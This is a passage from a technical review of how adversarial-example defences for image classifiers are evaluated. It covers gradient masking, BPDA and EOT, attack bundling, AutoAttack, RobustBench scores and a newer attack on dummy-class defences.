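Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. The designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but the encoding also leaves no usable gradient. Raising the pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero, and at 0.7 a digit jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope is undefined. The designers wrote a special attack for encoded images, and the 50% and 80% in the table come from that attack's failures.

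Athalye and colleagues got around the problem with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the output from the image, and the backward pass works back from the output to the image, multiplying the slopes of the layers. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it replaces the slope of the unusable layer with the slope of a similar smooth function. For level $k$ of an $l$-level thermometer, that function is

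$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

It is 0 below the threshold and rises with a slope of 1 above it. Rounding it up gives the exact code. (The paper has it rounded down, presumably by mistake, since that would turn 0.66 into ten zeros.) For a pixel at 0.66, the slope is 1 at the first six levels and 0 at the other four, so the attack now has a gradient to follow.

Many defences put a cleaning step $g$ in front of the classifier $f$. If $g$ returns nearly the same image it received, its slope is close to that of a function that does nothing, and BPDA can skip it on the way back:

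$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Using the smooth function only on the backward pass makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but it still reaches an adversarial example. Using it on the forward pass as well worked far worse against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend, probably because the attack was then searching for adversarial examples of a different network.

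Gradients can also shatter by accident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three major conferences. One combined many small networks whose outputs together form an error-correcting code for the class. Its implementation passed the outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that loses numerical precision. Removing the unnecessary steps and attacking the gap between logits cut the robust accuracy from a reported 57% to under 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels from five starting points, and keeping any adversarial example found along the way, brought it below 5%.

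Another of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners Take All, is designed to shatter its gradients. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps. The gradient exists, but it describes the loss only in a small region around the current image. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area from 20,000 random perturbations of the image. An attack using this estimate reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%.

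### Random gradients

Random resizing and padding, the third defence in the table, scales each 299-pixel-wide image to a random size and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. A gradient computed for one placement may be wrong for the next. The paper that introduced the defence reported attacks on a small fixed set of placements. The resulting images fooled the network at those placements but often not at others. The paper dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

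The repair is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It attacks the average output over the random transformations $t$, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

At every step, the attack draws $k$ new transformations and averages their gradients. Averaging keeps the direction the gradients share and shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, or about 6 for 40 samples. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reached the target label on every image. They counted an image as fooled only if the network misclassified it ten times out of ten, to guard against lucky successes from the randomness.

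An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness each time it computes a gradient. Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defences from 2020, blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the logits over the blends. Its original evaluation averaged the changes found by several complete PGD attacks, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging the changes from attacks that have each failed is unlikely to produce one that works. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient computation, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

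Lucky successes inflated the count of adversarial examples for another of the thirteen defences, which was based on generative models. It misclassified unaltered test images 5–10% of the time, and trying a few thousand random changes on each image pushed its MNIST accuracy below 50%, mostly by chance. Tramèr's team did not consider this a successful attack and looked for changes that fooled the network reliably.

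### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The backward pass multiplies many slopes together. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of 1.5 multiply to about $4 \times 10^{17}$. Defences that run an image through a long computation before classifying it can therefore have gradients that are far too small or too large to use.

PixelDefend is a defense that uses a generative model, trained on ordinary images, to move each input to a more probable image nearby. The PixelDefend paper argued that a direct attack on the whole system was impractical because gradients vanish and the attack takes too much computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided the long computation by treating the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged on the backward pass, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

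The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each MNIST image with a similar one that a generator network $G$ can produce. The team searched over generator inputs instead of pixels, looking for a $z$ such that $G(z)$ is close to the original image but gets the wrong label. A perfect version of the defence would return $G(z)$ unchanged, so this attack doesn't need a gradient through the defence. Such images exist, so a perfect Defense-GAN would have 0% accuracy. The real one finds its replacement by an imprecise search, which changes many of these images enough that they no longer fool the classifier. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy. The remaining accuracy therefore depends on the defence's search being imprecise, which is a weak basis for security.

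Diffusion-based purification revived the idea of cleaning images before classifying them. It does this with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing combined with a testing tool, reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) re-examined the defence's high scores. They found that earlier evaluations had computed the gradient through the diffusion steps incorrectly and had sampled too little of the randomness. With both faults corrected, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Talluri reports that Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same result. The faults resemble those of 2018, this time in a defence that combines a long computation with random noise.

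### The wrong objective

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. An attack then has to fool both the classifier and the detector, so raising the classifier's loss is not enough. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The weakest attacker doesn't know the detector exists, the second knows how the defender trained it but has to train a copy, and the strongest knows it completely.

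Six of the ten methods worked much less well than their authors believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors trains the network to put adversarial examples in an extra class. It caught 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner made for the unprotected MNIST network, but it had only learned to recognise examples made for that network. When they ran the same attack directly on the protected network, it succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. A second detector relied on the border pixels of real MNIST digits, which are almost always exactly zero. The attacks had made these pixels slightly positive, but an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid changing them.

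One detector uses dropout, the random switching-off of units. It runs the network 30 times on the same image and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first combined the logits and the variation score in one objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The variation score depends on probabilities, so, as with cross-entropy, no single weight $c$ suited the whole search. They then dropped the score and instead added up the logit gaps of many copies of the network, each with different units switched off. If all the copies agree on the target label, their outputs vary little, so the objective doesn't need to include the variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

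If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that a simple detector mostly withstood an adaptive attack by experts. Dropout still did better than the other nine defences, raising the mean distance on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. They called it the only defence that was "not completely broken", although the altered images still looked unchanged to people.

An attack's objective can also be wrong in a way that more searching can't fix. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, has a detector for each class and labels an image with the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack on this defence raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. A change that adds 10 to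 both raises the objective from 2 to 12, but the label stays the same. Tramèr's team instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the system set to reject 5% of clean images.

Even an attack that uses the logit gap as its objective can search in the wrong direction. Talluri cites work by Guo and colleagues on imbalanced gradients, where one term's gradient is so much larger than the other's that it alone determines the direction of the search. Their attack, which treats the terms separately, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

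### A search that stops too early

The Ensemble Diversity defence trains several networks to make different predictions for the wrong classes, then averages their outputs. This should not damage gradients. In the original paper, the defence had 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.01 and 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget. Ten such steps reach the edge of the budget only if they all go in the same direction, so an attack that starts in the wrong direction has too few steps to correct this and still reach the edge.

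Tramèr and colleagues changed the settings one after another:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Plus the Brendel and Bethge attack | 5% |
| The same attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so a researcher who checked only that the attack had converged would have reported 10%. The rest of the improvement came from the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts at a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and follows the class boundary back towards the original image. The defence's first evaluation used many attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD, so their agreement was weak evidence.

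Programming details can have the same effect as stopping early. In another of the thirteen evaluations, the PGD program moved each pixel in proportion to its gradient instead of using only the gradient's sign. Because the cross-entropy gradient is tiny when the network is confident, the program barely changed the images that needed the most change. At a budget of 0.1, this version succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit gap.

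### Why adaptive attacks were not enough

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that they should test defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Their own attacks still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they studied. They had picked the defences for variety before attacking them and reported every result, so selective reporting doesn't explain the finding.

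A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The better attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers. For example, one detector rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction or if an attack on the image takes too many steps. The original evaluation tried to defeat both checks with a four-term objective. Tramèr's team instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and moved it in a straight line back towards the original image, using binary search to find a point that passed both checks.

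No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and the team concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Readers therefore can't easily judge the quality of a robustness score. Two papers can both report an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence, but one attack may be close to the best possible while the other can't succeed because of its objective.

### Warning signs

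Some results are nearly impossible unless the attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues list five of them:

- A one-step attack finds more adversarial examples than an iterated one. The iterated attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success when the budget is unlimited.
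- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't produce many more successes.

The results in the thermometer encoding paper show the second sign of a failed attack. Adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. The network's robust accuracy was therefore at most 67%, so the 80% figure was too high.

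The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image uniform grey, a sign that the attack was failing. The paper that proposed the defence cited the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. A detector for altered speech recordings also survived some attacks with no limit on the change. When Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the attack, it always succeeded, with a median change only slightly larger than for the undefended system (46 against 41, on a scale of 65,536).

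In the Mixup Inference paper, the adaptive attack on an adversarially trained network did about as well as an attack that ignored the defence, which suggests that the adaptation wasn't working.

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing one. The original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training seemed sound, and Tramèr's team at first expected the defence to hold. None of the usual signs of a failed attack had appeared, but the attack's objective was flawed, and the defence's accuracy fell by 18 points once the team corrected it.

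### Automatic indicators of failure

Researchers often skip such checks because they take time and judgement. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways attacks fail, two of them previously unreported, and gives an automated test for each.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | BPDA |
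| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still falling when the attack stops | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the simplified network under attack but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
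| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the change | A different objective |

The second indicator compares the loss $L_0$ at the image with the losses $L_i$ at $s = 100$ random points within an L2 distance of 0.001:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

For the fourth, the program records $b_i$, the lowest loss found up to step $i$. (The attack here lowers its loss as it approaches the target label.) It then works out how much of the total improvement came in the last $k = 10$ of $n$ steps:

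$$D(x) = \frac{b_{n-k} - b_n}{b_1 - b_n}$$

The indicator triggers at 1%. If the loss fell from 10 to 2 over the whole attack, and from 2.4 to 2 in the last ten steps, then $D = 0.4/8$, or 5%, so the attack should run longer.

Pintor and colleagues used the third indicator to find an error in the PGD programs of four popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The programs returned the last image of the search even when only an earlier one had fooled the network, so an image could be counted as robust after the attack had found an adversarial example for it.

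They recommend checking the first two indicators on a small sample before the attack, since a problem there would waste the whole run. The next three are checked after the attack. If none of them triggers and the attack still fails, the researcher tests it without a budget. The program can make some repairs itself, such as returning the best image. The problems in the last two rows of the table usually require a person to design a new objective, which is consistent with the conclusion by Tramèr's team that adaptive attacks are hard to automate.

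Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known bugs but can't show that a program has none. Even if no indicator triggers, a stronger attack may succeed. The indicators can still help answer narrower questions. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), Gupta, Chen and colleagues asked why earlier studies disagreed about whether very large networks are easier to fool. They suspected failed attacks, so they attacked networks of ten sizes with PGD, checked the runs with the indicators and repeated the tests with AutoAttack. They detected no known failure, and the larger networks were more robust. Failed attacks are therefore a less likely explanation for the larger networks' advantage, though the measured accuracies are still upper bounds.

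### Defences that held up

Two of the nine defences from 2018 survived re-testing. For adversarial training with PGD, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8%, which was the tighter upper bound, and had run all the checks for obfuscated gradients. Cascade adversarial training, which adds examples made on one network to the training data of a second, fell only from 16% to 15%. Its original evaluation had used a strong attack and reported little robustness. At the same perturbation budget of 0.015, a network trained against PGD keeps over 70% accuracy. A defence that survives re-testing was evaluated soundly, but it may still offer very little robustness.

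Some defences from 2020 kept part of their accuracy under attack. After attacking asymmetrical adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used 10 restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more point. They believe the remaining 37% is close to the true value, but it is still less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell from 35% to 15% accuracy once the attack averaged its gradients over 40 random deletions. When they attacked the classifier without the reconstruction step, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, apparently because training on damaged images had made the classifier itself slightly more robust.

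Adding a new defence to adversarial training often made networks less robust. ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40%. Adding thermometer encoding or k-Winners Take All also reduced robustness. In each case, the defence probably weakened the attack used to generate training examples, so training didn't make the network robust to stronger attacks.

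Adversarial training can also mask gradients without any such addition. TRADES, a popular variant, combines a loss for accuracy on clean images with a penalty for giving different outputs on clean and attacked ones. According to Talluri, Li and colleagues (2025) found that TRADES can mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight, which makes the network look more robust under attack than it is. They propose testing whether the attack has converged and suggest adding random noise during training to prevent the masking. Because masking depends on these settings, it can still occur in one TRADES network even if another, trained with different settings, passes the test.

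## Combining attacks into standard test suites

Most papers that propose a defence run several attacks, because an attack that fails on one network may succeed on another. How researchers combine the results also affects the bound. Goodfellow gives the example of a network with an error rate of 1% on unaltered images and 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. An attacker would use the third attack, so a paper that lists all three figures can mislead readers into thinking the network withstands most attacks. The average, about 38%, is also misleading, because adding weak attacks would lower it.

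### The worst result for each image

Reporting only the highest error rate is an improvement, but it can still be far too low. Goodfellow illustrates this with two images and two attacks, where 1 means that the network misclassifies the result:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Neither attack gets above 50%, yet both images have adversarial examples. Goodfellow's remedy, attack bundling, is to count an image as fooled if any of the attacks fools it, and only then to average over the images. With $s_a(x)$ and $v(x)$ defined as before, and a set $A$ of attacks,

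$$\max_{a \in A} \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_{a \in A} s_a(x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x v(x)$$

The left side is the highest error rate of any single attack, the middle is the bundled error rate, and the right side is the true adversarial error. The left and middle can be almost 100 points apart. Suppose there are $n$ images and $n$ attacks, each of which fools a different image. Each attack has an error rate of $1/n$, but the bundled and true error rates are both 100%. With 100 images, a paper that reported only the highest single-attack error rate would report 1%.

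Adding an attack to the bundle can tighten the bound but never loosen it. For each image, the maximum over a larger set of attacks either stays the same or rises from 0 to 1, so measured robust accuracy stays the same or falls. Even a very weak attack does no harm beyond adding computing time, as long as it obeys the same threat model as the others. The bundled error equals the true error if each vulnerable image has at least one attack that succeeds on it, while the highest single error rate is exact only if one attack succeeds on all of them.

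Restarting PGD from several random points already combines attacks, since each restart acts as a separate attack. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can save time by dropping an image once one attack on it succeeds. To measure distances instead, a researcher can keep the smallest successful change for each image, which gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε.

Bundling helps most when the attacks fail on different images. Goodfellow tried it on an MNIST network with random noise and two versions of PGD, one with 40 steps and one with 1,000 smaller steps. The bundle was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone, and adding restarts strengthened it further. He advises judging a defence by the bundled figure and using the separate figures to diagnose problems such as gradient masking.

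### Testing whether the bound is tight

Combining poor attacks still gives a poor bound. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues can be read as a set of tests for this problem. They mainly ask researchers to use an adaptive attack, which means working out what could defeat the particular defence and then trying it. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers chose those settings on older defences. Carlini and colleagues also reject evaluations against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors, but only to show how weak some detectors were, and they now discourage others from citing that study as a precedent.

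Other recommendations concern the search itself. An attack's success rate should level off as the number of steps grows, since an attack that is still improving has stopped too early. The rate should also rise towards 100% as the perturbation budget grows. Evaluators should compare several attacks image by image, as in bundling. Failing one of these tests is good evidence that the bound is loose, but an attack can pass them all and still miss most of the adversarial examples.

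Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found a striking case. They took an MNIST network that Mądry's team had trained against L∞ changes and attacked it with an L2 budget of 2.0, using 500 test images:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.8% |
| PGD, one start | 81.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 10,000 iterations | 65.2% |
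| Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 64.4% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 53.6% |
| The team's own attack | 3.2% |

The Carlini and Wagner attack would have passed both tests of the search. Ten times as many iterations lowered accuracy by less than a point, and accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, from 88.8% at 1.0 to 46.8% at 3.0. But the measured accuracy was still about 61 points too high at a budget of 2.0. The network was never meant to resist L2 changes, so its low accuracy is unsurprising, but the established attacks made it look much more robust than it was.

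The team's attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions. Bastani and colleagues had searched only the region around the original image. The team's attack instead starts from an image that the network assigns to another class, finds the closest adversarial example in that image's region, and then samples nearby regions for a closer example. It checks up to 500 regions from each starting point and doesn't follow the gradient of a loss, so it has no step size to tune.

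Across nine networks and several budgets, each established attack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 percentage points in at least one case. The new attack was never more than 5 points above the best result. On CIFAR-10, though, the Carlini and Wagner attack did slightly better than the new one on average, so a researcher who knew only those results would have had good reason to trust the Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST.

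The path of an attack can't replace this kind of comparison either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD on small networks trained to recognise clothing in Fashion-MNIST images. Two networks, adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, had very different robust accuracies, but their average loss curves looked alike and their gradients changed direction in similar ways. The networks differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first wrong answer. This was a small study with one network design, but it suggests that robustness shouldn't be inferred from a smooth loss curve.

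### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, after finding that the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss commonly weakened PGD evaluations. With a fixed step size, PGD's loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, at a lower value than a better search could reach, and running it for longer made little difference.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget, and halves it when progress slows. Each update also carries over part of the previous one as momentum. In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of these cases:

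- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the best loss found has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best image found so far. The early steps explore the whole budget, and the later ones refine the best image. A longer run spaces the step-size reviews further apart, so it explores for longer instead of repeating small steps at the end.

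The second change is a new objective, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the logit gap from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Dividing it by $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$ makes the objective independent of the scale of the logits. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0, with the first class correct, give a DLR of −2/5 = −0.4. If training multiplies all the logits by 100, the gap grows from 2 to 200, but DLR stays at −0.4. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because dividing by $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ would give −1 for every correctly classified image, so the attack would have a gradient of zero.

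The rounding problem that protected distilled networks shows why the scale of the logits matters. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's study had 81.30% clean accuracy and kept 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, because nearly all the gradient entries had rounded to zero. With a targeted version of DLR, accuracy fell to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made cross-entropy work much better. The plain logit gap avoids the softmax, but in principle extreme scaling could disrupt it too. In tests on 43 networks, attacks using the logit gap left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

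Averaged over those 43 networks, the choice of objective mattered more than the automatic step size:

| Objective | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit gap | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Auto-PGD lowered the averages by only one or two points compared with the strongest setting of ordinary PGD, while replacing cross-entropy lowered them by four or five. Its main benefit is that nobody has to find that setting. It did worse than the best PGD version on some networks, mostly ones with masked gradients, where very large steps of 2ε worked best throughout.

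AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and targeted DLR, and adds two existing attacks that Croce and Hein had helped to develop. FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, treating the class boundary as locally flat. The Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores. The table shows how each did alone on 49 networks without random components:

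| Attack | Search for each image | Lower accuracy than the original paper | Largest gap to the best single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 100 steps towards each of 9 classes | 45 of 49 | 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps towards each of 9 classes | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

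Every attack in AutoAttack failed badly on at least one network, although targeted DLR failed much less badly than the others. The Square Attack improved on the published figure for all nine MNIST networks, although it looks weak overall. AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, and AutoAttack tries only the nine with the highest scores on the clean image.

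For many adversarially trained networks, combining attacks lowers measured accuracy very little compared with the best single attack. On the CIFAR-10 network from Carmon and colleagues, targeted DLR alone left 59.54% accuracy and all four attacks together left 59.53%. The gap was larger on one network from Wang and Zhang, where the best single attack left 31.19% and the combination left 29.35%. Combining attacks mainly protects against picking the wrong one, since cross-entropy alone would have left that second network with 59.09%.

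### Re-testing published defences

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to 0%. Most of the others lost between two and seven points. Some of the original papers had tested only part of the test set, so sampling may account for some of the smallest differences.

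The exception was the network from Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure. Qin and colleagues had run a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein also tested nine versions of defences with random components. For these, they averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the class boundary that a little randomness can make the network classify them correctly again. Accuracy fell in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven.

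On ImageNet, they tested a network with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 33.38% in the original paper.

The results are strong evidence that evaluations in 2020 often missed adversarial examples. AutoAttack was not tailored to any of the defences, yet it nearly always found more adversarial examples than their designers had. The papers had appeared at leading conferences, and some of the researchers had tried to follow the previous year's guidelines. Croce and Hein still recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

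### RobustBench and its scores

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to create public leaderboards of robust networks. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, had reported averages over attacks instead of the worst case. Another, RobustML, had relied entirely on outside researchers to attack the listed defences, and they seldom did. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry itself, without relying on the submitters, and also accepts results from stronger attacks. Each entry shows the network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for it.

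To qualify for the leaderboard, a network must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same image and classify it without running an optimisation loop. These rules exclude many of the defences that make gradients useless. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack works reliably on such defences. The leaderboard is therefore more trustworthy for the networks it lists, but it provides little information about defences that don't qualify.

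AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets all three conditions. Xiao and colleagues claimed 52.4% robust accuracy for their k-Winners Take All defence, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Unusually, the Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, although it uses less information about the network. Running the Square Attack 30 times instead of once brought accuracy down to 7.40%, and an adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence almost completely. AutoAttack now prints a warning if the Square Attack removes more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

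According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), the ranking that researchers report most often is for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack leaves Mądry and colleagues' network with 44.04% in that setting. The leading score was 66.56% in 2021, and in April 2026 it was 73.71% on RobustBench. That network dates from 2024, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. The top two entries for CIFAR-10 and for the similar but harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, are:

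| Dataset and rank | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, second (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, first | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, second (MeanSparse) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse would be first on both leaderboards if RobustBench ranked networks by AutoAttack alone. It modifies a network that others have trained, suppressing small variations in its internal features. This seems to add about two points of robustness on each dataset under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which replaces the slope of the suppression step on the backward pass, removes the whole gain and leaves both networks slightly below first place. The differences are small, but papers on new defences often report improvements of the same size.

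These scores also don't show how much clean accuracy is lost by making a network robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind but objects that it has no ordinary networks for comparison. The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed over time, but *VanillaBench* still finds it substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

### A defence that AutoAttack overrates

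A larger failure came from defences with dummy classes. For CIFAR-10, such a network has 20 logits instead of 10, so each real class has a dummy partner. It learns to put clean images in the real class and adversarial examples in the matching dummy class. When the network is used, it converts a dummy answer back to the real class, so an altered cat image classified as "dummy cat" counts as a cat.

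AutoAttack tries to push some other logit above that of the true class, and the easiest one to raise is usually the dummy. The attack reaches its objective, but the network's final answer is still correct. Targeting a particular wrong class doesn't fully solve this, because the targeted DLR compares that class only with the true class, and the dummy's logit can stay above both. An attack actually succeeds when

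$$\max(z_y,\ z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

where $K$ is the number of real classes and $y+K$ is the true class's dummy.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that lowers both logits at once. At each step, it gives more weight to the larger one, with the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

on the true class and $1-\alpha$ on the dummy. With $c = 2$, close to the value that worked best, a true-class logit one higher than the dummy's gets a weight of about 88%. Switching abruptly between the two logits worked less well. The results at a budget of 8/255, for three training methods combined with dummy classes, were:

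| Training method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, DAWA | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

These results are for 1,000 steps. On the first CIFAR-10 network, a 100-step version already reduced accuracy to 32.01%, and it brought accuracy below AutoAttack's final result after three steps. A figure caption in the paper gives somewhat different accuracies for the same network, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under DAWA, but the gap is about as large.

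RobustBench's three conditions don't seem to exclude networks with dummy classes, because these networks have gradients, always give the same output for the same input and need no optimisation loop. AutoAttack fails against them because of its objective, so taking more steps towards that objective would probably not have helped much.

### Rounding errors in the gradient

Yu and colleagues also describe earlier work that traces some overestimates to small rounding errors. A gradient doesn't have to become zero to mislead an attack. With cross-entropy and two classes, the gradient at one pixel is

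$$-(1-p_y)\,g_y + p_w\,g_w$$

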